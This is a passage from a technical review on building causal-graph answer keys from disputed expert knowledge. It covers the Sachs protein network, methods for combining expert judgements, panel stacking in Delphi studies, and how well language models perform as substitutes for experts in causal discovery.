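Other papers differ on particular arrows. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024) adds the three arrows that the algorithm missed, all of which run from the compounds PIP2, PIP3 and PLCγ to other parts of the network. Hu and van der Pas chose a version without links from those three compounds to the other eight, citing evidence that any such links are weak. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) deletes the arrow from PIP3 to PLCγ to avoid a loop. In *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model*, Ramsey and Andrews (2018) went through the network arrow by arrow and found it "somewhat unclear" what the ground truth was. Their supplemented version adds eight undirected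 connections.

### Feedback and the dispute over Raf and Mek

Much of the trouble comes from feedback, which a causal graph without loops can't represent. The biologists' diagram shows PIP2 and PIP3 affecting each other. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* cites evidence that PIP3 activates the protein Akt and that Akt may reduce the production of PIP3. A researcher who needs a graph without loops has to drop one of the two arrows, even if both are real. *MissNODAG* points out that an algorithm that can find loops is then penalized for finding a real one.

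The most disputed arrow in the consensus network runs from the protein Raf to the protein Mek. The network has no effect of Mek on Raf, so blocking Mek should leave Raf unchanged, but in the data it strongly changed the amount of Raf. Mooij and Heskes therefore get an arrow from Mek to Raf when they rule out loops. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) gets the same arrow with a different method.

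The biologists may still be right that Raf affects Mek, since there may be feedback between the two. Ramsey and Andrews' algorithm drew arrows in both directions, which fits the literature they surveyed. The chemical used to block Mek may also have acted on other compounds, and an experiment can only settle the direction of an arrow if the experimenters know what they changed.

Conflicting data don't necessarily show that the experts are wrong, either. Biologists have long accepted that Mek affects another protein, Erk, but Mooij and Heskes found no visible relationship between the two in the measurements they plotted, and Ramsey and Andrews' algorithm left out the arrow from Mek to Erk. An effect can be real without showing up in such data, for example because a second path cancels it. Mooij and Heskes also discovered an error in the published data, where the first 848 measurements of Raf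 and Mek under one treatment are identical to those under another.

Mooij and Heskes also measured how well each graph fitted the data, using a score where lower is better. With linear equations and no loops, the consensus network scored 96.5, Sachs and colleagues' graph 92.0 and Mooij and Heskes' own graph 83.7. Allowing loops improved their score to 80.4. They had searched for the graph with the best score, so theirs was bound to do well, and a good fit doesn't prove the arrows are right. Still, the consensus network came last under every set of assumptions they tried, which is a reason to doubt that it fully describes these cells.

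### How one wrong arrow can change a ranking

*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes that the reference graph often varies by one or two arrows between studies. This matters because the best algorithms are about that close together. *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports results on these data for eight versions of three algorithms (SEA, AVICI and DCDI). AUC here measures how well each version separates real arrows from absent ones.

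| Algorithm | SHD (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SEA+KCI+CORR | 13 | 0.71 |
| SEA+KCI | 14 | 0.63 |
| AVICI-L+R | 14 | 0.83 |
| SEA+CORR | 15 | 0.70 |
| AVICI-R | 18 | 0.65 |
| AVICI-L | 20 | 0.78 |
| DCDI-DSF | 20 | 0.59 |
| SEA | 24 | 0.54 |

Suppose that the reference has an arrow from Raf to Mek, that the first-place algorithm's graph has the same arrow, and that the graph from an algorithm with an SHD of 14 has it reversed. If we reverse the arrow in the reference, the leader's SHD rises from 13 to 14 and the other algorithm's falls from 14 to 13, so they swap places.

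If two versions of the reference differ by k arrows, the gap between two algorithms' SHD scores can change by up to 2k. Versions with 17 and 20 arrows differ by at least three, which could reverse the order of any two algorithms within five of each other, as the top five in the table all are. This is the worst case, and most changes to the reference would affect similar algorithms similarly. But even with the same reference, the order depends on the measure, since AVICI-L is joint sixth by SHD and second by AUC.

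SHD also makes weak results look better than they are. An algorithm that drew no arrows would have an SHD of 17 against a reference with 17 arrows. If the reference here was that size, drawing no arrows would score better than four of the eight algorithms did.

The same thing can happen when evaluators use the network to score explanations. Suppose an AI model predicts the amount of Mek in a cell from the other compounds, and two explanations each divide the credit among Raf, Erk and a protein called PKA. In Hu and van der Pas's version of the network, PKA affects Mek, and Mek affects Erk. Each explanation's score is the share of credit it gives to causes of Mek.

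| | Credit to Raf | Credit to PKA | Credit to Erk | Score if Raf affects Mek | Score if Mek affects Raf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Explanation 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Reversing one arrow turns a narrow win for explanation 1 into a clear win for explanation 2, although the model and both explanations are unchanged. An evaluator who knows that experts dispute an arrow can calculate the scores both ways. If the winner changes, the comparison depends on a question about biology that the evaluator can't answer by studying the model.

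## How are disagreements between experts resolved?

Experts may give an evaluator different causal graphs, but an answer key usually needs just one. Voting on each arrow seems a fair way to combine the graphs. Suppose an aid agency asks three experts how crop failure, famine and political conflict affect each other, and each expert draws two arrows.

| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes |
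|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop failure → famine | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Famine → conflict | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Conflict → crop failure | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |

Two of the three experts support each arrow in the majority's graph, and together the arrows form a loop, although none of the experts drew one. The evaluator can't use this graph to work out counterfactuals in the usual way, because Pearl's procedure recomputes each variable after its causes, which is impossible in a loop.

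### Why no voting rule is perfect

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2006), in *Aggregating causal judgements*, use this example to introduce a more general problem. They wanted a rule for combining graphs that meets four conditions:

1. It accepts any set of graphs, as long as no expert's own graph contains a loop.
2. It always produces a graph without loops.
3. It decides on each arrow using only the experts' opinions about that arrow, and it treats "yes" and "no" alike.
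4. It doesn't always copy the same expert.

Bradley and colleagues proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more variables. Majority voting, for example, fails the second. Anyone who combines experts' graphs therefore has to give up one of the conditions, and the paper examines the consequences of each choice.

Giving up the first condition does little harm if the experts agree on the order of events. When arrows can run only from earlier variables to later ones, voting cannot create a loop. The aid agency could add dates to its variables: this year's crop failure, the famine that follows, the conflict after that, and next year's crop failure. All three experts might then be right, because each may have described part of the same sequence.

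Majority voting also works if the experts can stand in a line so that, for every arrow, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents are on the other. The majority's graph is then the graph of the expert in the middle. The three famine experts can't line up this way. Each of them is the only opponent of one arrow, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, and there are only two ends.

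A stricter voting threshold can also prevent loops, but it breaks the third condition because it favours "no". An expert whose graph has no loops must reject at least one arrow in any possible loop. In a loop of four arrows, each expert can therefore support at most three, so average support for the four is at most 75%, and they can't all pass if each needs more than that. With m variables, each arrow must get more than (m − 1)/m of the votes. For 12 variables, the median in Tennant and colleagues' review of published graphs, that is almost 92%. Few disputed arrows would get that many votes, so the final graph might leave out many direct effects that most of the experts believe in.

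The agency could instead vote on one arrow at a time and reject any arrow that would close a loop. If it accepts crop failure → famine and then famine → conflict, it has to reject the third arrow and ends up with expert 1's graph. If it starts with a different pair of arrows, it ends up with expert 2's or expert 3's graph. A chair who knows the experts' opinions can therefore decide whose graph the agency adopts by choosing the order of the votes.

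Allowing loops would depart from the usual view that causal graphs have none. The remaining option is to let one trusted expert decide. Bradley and colleagues find this unattractive in general because it ignores what the others know, but they consider it an acceptable compromise in some cases if the whole group still supplies the probabilities.

### Combining probabilities

Some benchmarks need the strengths of effects as well as the causal arrows, and averaging the experts' numbers can create relationships that none of them believes in. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are unrelated. The first gives each event a probability of 20% and the second gives each 60%, so the average for each is 40%. The first expert expects the events to happen together 4% of the time and the second expects 36%, for an average of 20%. But two unrelated events with probabilities of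 40% would happen together only 16% of the time, so the averaged numbers make drought and instability look related.

Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing on the graph first. The group then averages the probability of each variable given its direct causes, and calculates all other probabilities from those averages. In this example, it would average the two probabilities separately and multiply them to get 16%. The procedure can also reduce the number of probabilities each expert has to supply, from 15 to nine in a version of the famine example with four yes-or-no variables.

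However, outvoted experts may be unsure how to answer later questions. Suppose the agreed graph has an arrow from crop failure to conflict, and one expert thinks that famine causes conflict instead. When asked how likely conflict is after a crop failure, this expert could answer from their own beliefs or assume that the group's graph is correct. The two answers may differ, so whoever asks the question needs to specify which one they want.

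### Workshops

In practice, researchers often resolve disagreements through discussion, as Ramsay and colleagues did for their graph of urinary infections in children. A core team drafted the graph, and specialists in fields such as emergency medicine, microbiology and kidney disease corrected and expanded it. The team then described every arrow in writing and asked for more comments. They decided against a more formal procedure because many of the arrows were uncontroversial and followed a clear sequence in time. Bradley and colleagues' theorem is not a problem in this situation.

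Ramsay and colleagues found much less agreement about strengths. They asked eight experts how readily different bacteria on a child's skin near the urinary tract cause an infection, relative to *E. coli*, set at 1. For one group, the Gram-positive bacteria, the answers ranged from 0.2 to 2.75. Five experts answered 0.5 or less, and two answered 2 or more. The average of 0.98 suggests that these bacteria are about as harmful as *E. coli*, but only one expert gave an answer close to that.

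The team therefore tested how much their conclusions depended on the uncertain probabilities. When they varied these by 20% in either direction, the predicted share of children who really had an infection ranged from 44% to 87%. *E. coli* remained the most likely cause throughout. An evaluator can use the same kind of check to find out which of a benchmark's results don't depend on the point in dispute.

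Workshops can also leave much of the work to the organisers. Rodrigues and colleagues hoped participants in their two-and-a-half-hour session would draw their own arrows, but people new to causal graphs found this hard, so the facilitators drew them. The groups ran out of time, and the research team added the missing arrows afterwards. Each group considered a different outcome, so the session produced no competing graphs of the same question.

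Rodrigues and colleagues then kept all 15 confounders from the experts and the literature, including the eight that appeared on only one list. This avoids missing a confounder that only one source identified, but it also keeps any mistake that appears in only one source. They emailed the graphs to the participants for approval and got few replies. Those who didn't reply may have agreed or may not have looked, so the final graph has less support from the experts than the number of participants suggests. Rodrigues and colleagues recommend holding several sessions and accept that experts may still end up with a set of graphs instead of one.

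### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method is more formal. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The organisers decide in advance how much agreement counts as consensus. Kashani, Ninan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *International Delphi consensus on acute kidney injury* to prepare a causal graph for computer models of intensive-care patients. They invited 56 experts, and 49 completed the first round. A statement reached consensus if at least 75% of the experts rated it 8 or higher out of 10.

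In the first round, the panel ranked harm from drugs and other toxic substances fourth among the causes of kidney injury. After the organisers refined the definitions and showed the experts the group's results, 96% rated it a leading cause. The new wording may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but some experts may also have moved towards what they took to be the majority's view. Because the organisers made both changes at once, it is impossible to separate the two effects.

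Kashani and colleagues drew the arrows themselves, without a panel vote, using the ratings and the experts' comments as a guide and avoiding loops. They also included some factors that had missed the 75% threshold, such as inflammation, with 72% agreement, and urinary obstruction, with 30% in the first round. The threshold therefore applies to the experts' agreement with certain statements about kidney injury, not to their agreement with any given arrow.

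If the panel had voted on arrows, a 75% approval threshold would not have been enough to rule out a loop. If a possible loop had four arrows and a different quarter of the experts rejected each one, every arrow would pass with exactly 75% approval and the loop would remain.

In *Constructing causal pathways for premature cardiovascular disease mortality using directed acyclic graphs*, Hasani, Musa and colleagues (2024) asked experts directly about the causal paths. They first drafted a graph from published studies using *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, a method that turns each study's conclusions into a small graph, assesses each arrow and merges the results. Twelve experts then judged the draft in a "fuzzy" Delphi process, which treats each rating as a range instead of an exact number, and reached consensus on 45 causal paths.

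This is closer to what a benchmark needs, because the experts agree on the paths themselves. However, starting from a draft risks anchoring the experts, as with the drafted criteria for sepsis. There is also little established practice to follow. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a review of methods for drawing these graphs, found limited information on how to consult experts.

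### Choosing the panel

Any measure of consensus depends on who answers. Only 24% of the kidney panel were intensive-care doctors without training in kidney medicine. Kashani and colleagues think this may have drawn attention towards processes in the kidney and away from the patient's circulation as a whole. For example, the survey did not list shock as a separate cause.

In *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity*, Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues (2024) describe a more serious version of this problem. They examined an influential Delphi study on how to end COVID-19 as a public health threat. Four chairs selected a core group of 40 experts, most of whom they already knew well, and the core group then proposed further members. Kepp and colleagues searched for the panellists' names in public campaigns to eliminate the virus, a policy called Zero-COVID. They found at least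 14 of the 40 core members and 73 of the 367 panellists who had agreed to be named. Only two of the 73 had disclosed this as a competing interest.

Stacking a panel can create consensus. Suppose experts in a field are evenly split over an arrow, and a panel of 40 includes 14 people chosen because they support it. If the other 26 are evenly split, 27 of the 40 (67.5%) will vote yes, which is below the usual 75% threshold. If the panel instead includes 20 committed supporters and the other 20 are evenly split, 30 will vote yes, and the arrow will pass.

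A stacked panel can also influence which questions come up. Kepp and colleagues point out that the study's 41 statements and 57 recommendations never mention lockdowns, loneliness or learning loss. The equivalent in a causal graph would be leaving out a variable, an error that experts can't correct by voting on the arrows between the remaining variables.

The commentary doesn't show that a different panel would have reached different conclusions, because it doesn't compare how campaigners and other members voted. Some of its authors had taken public positions too. *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* discloses that one author signed the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter that opposed lockdowns. Disclosing such interests is part of what the authors ask of others. They also want panels to review the evidence systematically before voting. For a causal graph,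 that would mean recording the evidence for each arrow, so that readers can check it without trusting the panel.

### Weighting experts by accuracy

Voting gives every expert the same influence, although some know more than others. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* for collecting partial knowledge from many people and accounting for differences between them. They asked 20 people about pairs of variables in Asia, a well-known eight-variable test graph about lung disease. Some participants were confident about nearly everything, while others' confidence varied from question to question. The group broadly agreed on some pairs but was divided on others.

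Lin and colleagues distinguish between experts who make mistakes and experts whose knowledge is accurate but incomplete. A lung specialist might know how smoking causes disease but have no opinion on whether foreign travel raises the risk of tuberculosis. A simple vote can go wrong if it treats a missing answer as a "no". If only two of ten specialists know about an arrow and both support it, the arrow would lose eight to two. It would win two to nil if only the experts who gave an opinion were counted.

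Evaluators can also give more weight to more accurate experts. One common method weights each expert's rating by one divided by that expert's error variance, which is the average squared size of their errors. Suppose three experts rate a causal influence on a scale from −10 to 10.

| | Rating | Error variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Expert 3 | −4 | 16 | 0.0625 |

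The simple average is 3.3, while the weighted average is about 7.0, because weighting gives the least accurate expert little influence. Lin and colleagues tried this kind of weighting on Alarm, a test graph with 37 variables. They simulated one good expert, three moderate ones and one poor one, and collected up to 100 comparisons, although 37 variables form 666 pairs. Simple averaging recovered part of the causal order, and weighting recovered it more clearly.

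The simulation gives the method an advantage because the simulation's designers set each expert's accuracy. In practice, an evaluator could test experts on questions from their field whose answers are known. This assumes that someone who does well on those questions will also do well on the disputed ones, which may be in a different specialty. The evaluator could also trust experts more when they agree with the group, but this would reward experts for sharing any misconception that most of the group holds. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that shared false beliefs are hard to detect and that methods for controlling the quality of a crowd's answers are far from mature.

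### Asking about the most uncertain arrows

Experts' time is limited, so it makes sense to ask them about the arrows that matter most. *Causal Preference Elicitation* proposes a method for choosing the questions:

1. Use data to generate many candidate graphs, each with a weight that reflects how plausible it is.
2. For each pair of variables, predict how an expert would answer if each candidate were true.
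3. Ask about the pair for which the candidates give confident but conflicting predictions.
4. Raise the weights of the graphs that predicted the expert's answer, lower the others and repeat.

Suppose two equally plausible candidate graphs differ only in whether the protein Raf affects Mek or the other way round, and an expert gets such directions right 80% of the time. If the expert chooses Raf → Mek, the probability of that graph rises from 50% to 80%. The same calculation can combine the answers of experts who disagree. If a second expert, who is right 90% of the time, chooses the opposite direction, the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%. The evaluator ends up with a probability for each graph and doesn't have to decide which expert is right.

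The paper tested the method on Sachs and colleagues' 2005 measurements of immune cells. After 40 questions, the graph had about 14 fewer wrong arrows than at the start. That is a large improvement, but the 11 variables form only 55 pairs, so 40 questions could cover most of them. The "expert" was a computer program that answered from the published reference graph, and the paper scored the results against the same graph. The test shows that the method chooses informative questions, since it did better than choosing them at random. It provides no evidence about human experts, who disagree about parts of that graph.

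The paper also proves that the method will eventually find the true graph, as far as the data and answers can determine it, if the expert is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. But an expert who has learned something false will repeat it every time, and the method would count each repetition as new evidence, increasing its confidence in the mistake. Asking different experts helps only if they didn't all learn it from the same source.

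### Letting data overrule a guess

An expert's guess does less harm if data can override it. *From Guess2Graph* applies this idea to algorithms that start with a connection between every pair of variables and remove a connection when a statistical test indicates that the two variables are unrelated once certain others are held fixed. With limited data, some tests give the wrong answer. The order of testing matters because each false connection that remains leads to more tests, and so more chances to remove a true connection by mistake.

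The method therefore starts by testing the connections that the expert thinks are false. If the expert is right, it removes these early and runs fewer tests on the true connections. If the expert is wrong, it tests a true connection earlier than it should, but removes it only if the data count against it. With enough data, the method finds the right connections however bad the expert's guess was, provided that the algorithm's usual assumptions hold, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes.

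Adding expert guesses to a standard algorithm improved its performance by up to 5%. A version redesigned to make better use of them improved by up to 30% when the guesses were accurate. The redesigned version also provably benefits on average with limited data, as long as the expert does better than random guessing.

An evaluator with two experts could run the algorithm once with each expert's guess. If both runs keep a connection, the dispute doesn't affect it. If only one does, the data are too weak to settle the dispute. But the method mainly concerns whether two variables are directly connected, so it would not resolve a dispute about direction, like the one over Raf and Mek.

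### Checking whether statements fit together

Experts' statements can also be compared by how well they fit together. In *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility*, Jahn and Janzing (2026) start with a list of total effects, one for each pair of variables. They assume that the effects are linear and that the statements agree on the causal order. Any such list then fits exactly one complete causal model, so no list is outright inconsistent, but some lists fit a model that is hard to believe.

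Suppose infection raises both fever and lactate, and fever has no effect on lactate. All three variables are standardized to a variance of 1, and infection has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two. Fever and lactate then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two experts agree about the effects of infection but disagree about whether fever affects lactate.

| Claimed total effect | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
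|---|---|---|
| Infection on fever | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Infection on lactate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fever on lactate | 0 | 0.36 |
| Compatibility score | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Expert 1's claim explains none of the 0.36 correlation between fever and lactate when we look at the pair alone, but all of it when we add infection. Expert 2's claim explains the correlation when we look at the pair alone, but predicts too high a correlation when we add infection. According to expert 2, 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216 of infection's effect on lactate goes through fever, which leaves a direct effect of 0.384. As a common cause, infection should therefore add 0.6 × 0.384 = 0.23 to the correlation between fever and lactate, for a total of 0.59. The observed correlation is only 0.36, so expert 2 needs some hidden factor that contributes −0.23.

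Jahn and Janzing assume that adding variables to a model should generally reduce the part of the correlations that hidden factors have to explain. For each pair of variables, they square this unexplained part when the pair is considered alone and subtract its square in the full model. The compatibility score is the sum of these differences over all pairs. Here it is 0.36² = 0.13 for expert 1 and −0.23² = −0.05 for expert 2. A negative score counts as evidence against a list of statements.

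In tests on random models, the share of lists with positive scores fell as larger errors were added to the true effects. The score worked better with more variables and denser graphs, and less well with very few arrows. A version for statements without numbers counts violations of the rules that any consistent set of such statements must follow.

This approach can compare experts when nobody knows the right answer, but it can't prove that either of them is right. A hidden factor could cancel an effect, though this is unlikely. The numerical version also requires the experts to agree on the causal order, so an evaluator can't use it to decide which way a disputed arrow should point.

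### Scoring when experts still disagree

If experts still disagree, an evaluator can keep more than one causal graph. Suppose a model forecasts famine from crop failure, conflict and announcements of food aid. Three experts agree that crop failure causes famine and that food aid is a response to it. Two of them think that conflict causes famine (graph 1), while the third thinks that famine causes conflict (graph 2). Two explanations of the same forecast divide the credit differently among the three inputs.

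| | Crop failure | Conflict | Food aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation P | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Explanation Q | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

An explanation's score is the share of its credit that goes to causes of famine. The explanation that scores highest depends on how the evaluator handles the experts' dispute.

| Scoring rule | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 only | 0.90 | 0.70 | P |
| Graph 2 only | 0.40 | 0.70 | Q |
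| Average, with equal weight for each graph | 0.65 | 0.70 | Q |
| Average, with equal weight for each expert | 0.73 | 0.70 | P |
| Ignore the credit given to conflict | 0.80 | 0.70 | P |

The two averages disagree because two experts share graph 1. Giving each expert equal weight makes sense if they reached their opinions independently. If the two who agree had the same teacher, their votes are closer to one opinion than two, and weighting the graphs equally may be fairer. P wins whenever graph 1 has a weight above 60%. Publishing this threshold would be more informative than publishing a single average, because readers could compare it with their own confidence in the graph.

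Scoring only what the experts agree on can affect which explanation wins. The last row leaves out half of P's credit and rescales the rest, so 0.4 out of 0.5 becomes 0.8. If the evaluator counted the credit for conflict as wrong instead, P would get 0.4 and lose. The rule also makes the test easier to game, since an explanation could put most of its credit on disputed inputs and be judged only on the remainder. Evaluators who use this rule should report how much of each explanation they left unscored.

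An evaluator can avoid these choices by scoring explanations separately against each expert's knowledge. For example, the evaluator could run Havaldar and colleagues' pipeline once with each expert's list of criteria. The results become harder to read with many experts, but the evaluator can group experts whose graphs lead to the same ranking.

Evaluators who do average should average the scores rather than the answer keys. Suppose a different famine model uses only crop yields. In one expert's graph, conflict damages crops, so a certain rise in conflict increases the model's forecast by 10 points. In another expert's graph, it doesn't, so the forecast stays the same. Averaging the two answers gives a key of 5 points, and an explanation that reports 5 would get a perfect score even though it is wrong according to both graphs. If evaluators instead score it against each graph and average the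 results, its error is 5 points.

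## Can language models stand in for the experts?

Running panels and comparing several experts' graphs takes a lot of their time. Fifty variables form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If judging a pair takes a minute, one expert needs about 20 hours and a panel of five needs about 100. The triplet method would involve 19,600 groups of three. Language models can answer that many questions quickly and on almost any subject, so researchers have tried using them in place of experts. The results depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask.

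### Direction is easier than existence

Much of the early optimism came from testing whether models could tell cause from effect. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) asked models which variable was the cause in each of the Tübingen pairs, a standard collection of related variables. According to *CausalEval* (2024), GPT-4 was right 96% of the time, better than statistical methods that work from data. *Causal Parrots* (2023) objected that this doesn't show an ability to infer causes, and that the creators of the 108 pairs don't guarantee that all their answers are correct. The first objection matters less for an answer key, because an evaluator mostly wants experts to supply what is already known.

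In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) asked OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano two separate questions about pairs of variables: whether a direct or indirect causal relationship between them was plausible, and which way it ran.

| Graph | Correct about direction | Correct about existence |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 100% | 68.4% |
| Sports (football results) | 100% | 91.7% |
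| SimSUM (respiratory disease) | 100% | 76.0% |
| Property (property investment) | 83.9% | 43.9% |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 82.8% | 52.2% |
| Average | 93.3% | 66.4% |

Some of the apparent errors may be due to flaws in the graphs. The Alarm graph has no causal path between a kinked breathing tube and a shunt (blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen), but Tench and Demeester accept that a model could reasonably expect one.

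Models do worse when asked whether an effect is direct. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models this question about every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs. The models answered yes far too often. On Hepar2, a medical graph, the larger models found 59% of the true arrows on average, but only about 9% of their yes answers were correct. On the largest graph, with 186 variables, that share was about 2%. The models were least reliable on this graph, where they would have saved the most time, since a human would need more than 500 hours to judge all 34,410 ordered pairs.

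The models mistook 40% of indirect effects for direct ones. They accepted 36% of the arrows that reversed a true one, and 28% of the other absent arrows. They reported at least 80% confidence in more than 80% of their mistakes about indirect and reversed effects.

The 36% seems to conflict with gpt-5-nano's 93% on direction partly because the questions differ. Gpt-5-nano had to choose between two directions, whereas a model asked a yes-or-no question about one direction at a time can accept both. The question format doesn't explain all the errors, because some remained when Kumar and colleagues tried a version with three possible answers. Still, an evaluator who needs only a causal order has more reason to use a language model than one who needs every direct arrow.

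### Strengths

In *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), the models received a finished graph and estimated the strengths of its causal links. For each variable, a model received descriptions of that variable and its direct causes, then wrote a linear equation like the earlier ones for blood pressure and lactate. The researchers compared the coefficients with published values for seven graphs. They ran each of three models 25 times per graph, with random sampling turned off.

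Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked effects by size better than the two Llama models on six of the seven graphs. But its numbers, like those of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), changed from run to run even without random sampling. On a four-variable graph of food security, Gemini put a variable's causes in the right order in about half of its runs, and the Llama models never did. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), was almost perfectly consistent but usually less accurate.

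Yamaoka and colleagues then added one false arrow at a time to a graph of household spending. The models should have given each false arrow a strength near zero, but they struggled to do so. Gemini's error rose from 1.00 to between 1.24 and 1.99, depending on the arrow. Part of the rise comes from the false arrow's own coefficient, so the other estimates didn't necessarily get worse. The result is still a reason not to have one model draw the graph and then fill in the numbers, because it will probably assign real effects to any false arrows it draws.

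### Graphs from scientific papers

A model could also extract the graph from a paper in which researchers explain what they believe. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues built a benchmark for this in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025). They searched two open-access publishers for papers with a "causal loop diagram" and kept 292 that had a single main diagram. The diagrams had an average of 25 variables and 37 arrows. Economics undergraduates copied out the arrows. Language models then cleaned up each paper's text and removed passages that gave the diagram away. The models being tested had to reconstruct the diagram from the remaining text.

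A second annotator copied 37 of the diagrams again and agreed almost perfectly with the first (κ = 0.987). This shows that the students copied accurately, but the benchmark doesn't check whether the papers' causal claims are correct.

The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.535 on F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect answer. It scored 0.551 when it was given the variables' names and only had to find the arrows. About 58% of the arrows it proposed were in the diagram, and it found about 54% of the diagram's arrows.

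These scores understate how sensible the answers were. In the main test, 85–90% of the models' arrows had some support in the text, but only 17–33% matched the diagram. Fewer than 1.1% of the matched arrows pointed the wrong way. Many of the mismatches may therefore be plausible effects that the authors chose to leave out. Some of the diagram's variables also never appear in the text, and scores were about half as high for the papers that mentioned the fewest variables as for those that mentioned the most. Even with a perfect copy, an evaluator couldn't use the usual procedure for counterfactuals on 90% of the diagrams, because they contain feedback loops.

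Short texts are not always easier for language models. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on detecting whether a passage states a causal link and on extracting the phrases that name the cause and effect. The best scores were 49.6% for detection and 47.1% for extraction. The model that was best at detection scored only 2.5% at extraction, so some failures may come more from trouble following instructions than from trouble understanding causes.

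### Combining a model's advice with data

A language model that is often wrong can still help if data limit the effect of its errors. Tench and Demeester run eight causal discovery algorithms on the same data and keep a connection between two variables if most of the algorithms find it. If only a minority do, they use a language model to judge whether a causal relationship is plausible. They also use the model to choose the direction when the algorithms don't largely agree on it.

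Simulations with advisers of varying accuracy tested how good the advice has to be. The method began to beat a standard way of averaging graphs without an adviser when the adviser was right about 50% of the time on both the existence and the direction of connections, and it improved steadily as the adviser became more accurate. GPT-5-nano reaches this accuracy on average, but not for existence in the Property graph. Asking the adviser about every connection, including those on which most algorithms agreed, generally made the results worse because it gave the adviser more chances to reject true connections.

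The method worked best overall when limited to two questions per variable. For 50 variables, that means at most 100 questions instead of 1,225. A human expert could answer those 100 in under two hours, at a minute each. Choosing the questions well may therefore make the language model unnecessary, at least when suitable data exist.

In *Causal Ensemble Agent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the language model less power. Their system runs six algorithms on many resampled versions of the data and records how often each one finds a given connection. If the average is close to the cut-off, GPT-5.5 rates how much to trust each algorithm on that connection, from 0 to 10. Suppose three algorithms find a connection in 90%, 40% and 20% of their runs, for an average of 50%. If GPT-5.5 rates them 8, 1 and 1, the weighted average is 78%.

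The table compares this referee with equal weights and with GPT-5.5 drawing the whole graph itself. The numbers are errors, so 0 is perfect.

| Graph | Equal weights | GPT-5.5 as referee | GPT-5.5 draws the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.147 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Asia | 0.281 | 0.093 | 0.000 |
| Child | 0.260 | 0.140 | 0.665 |
| Sachs | 0.456 | 0.169 | 0.441 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.156 |

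The referee also had the lowest error of the three on the other three graphs. Its main weakness is that it generally can't recover a connection that all the algorithms miss. Asia is the only graph on which GPT-5.5 did better alone, and Li and colleagues suspect it had memorized the answer.

### Is success just recall?

Asia, Alarm and similar graphs have been in textbooks and software packages for decades, so they are probably in language models' training data. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested for this by giving a model only a dataset's name and asking for its variables. The model listed the variables of Cancer, Child and Alarm perfectly. This is strong evidence of memorization, because nobody could work out Alarm's 37 variables from its name. The model also supplied every arrow in Asia,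 Cancer and Earthquake when given the variables, but that is weaker evidence because the arrows are easy to guess.

*DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model's draft of a causal graph with statistical tests, found no sign that the model had memorized the benchmarks. The model couldn't complete distinctive sentences from the papers that introduced the benchmarks or identify those papers from descriptions of the variables. But a model can memorize a graph without memorizing its source, so these checks can't rule out recall.

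A correct arrow in an answer key is equally useful whether the model recalled it or worked it out. But evaluators would need the model for graphs that nobody has drawn yet, and a high score on a memorized graph is weak evidence of how it will do on those. Researchers have tried several tests that avoid this problem.

The simplest way to check for recall is to rename the variables. Replacing "smoking" with "X1" prevents recall, but it also hides the meaning that an expert would rely on, so a low score is hard to interpret. Rewording the names while keeping their meaning would be a fairer test. A large drop in accuracy would then suggest the model had relied on the published wording.

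Another option is to use graphs that have never been published. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) generates random graph structures and fills them with real concepts from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims. The model may have seen each claim before, but almost certainly not the whole graph. This tests whether the model can assemble known facts, which is close to what an evaluator would ask it to do.

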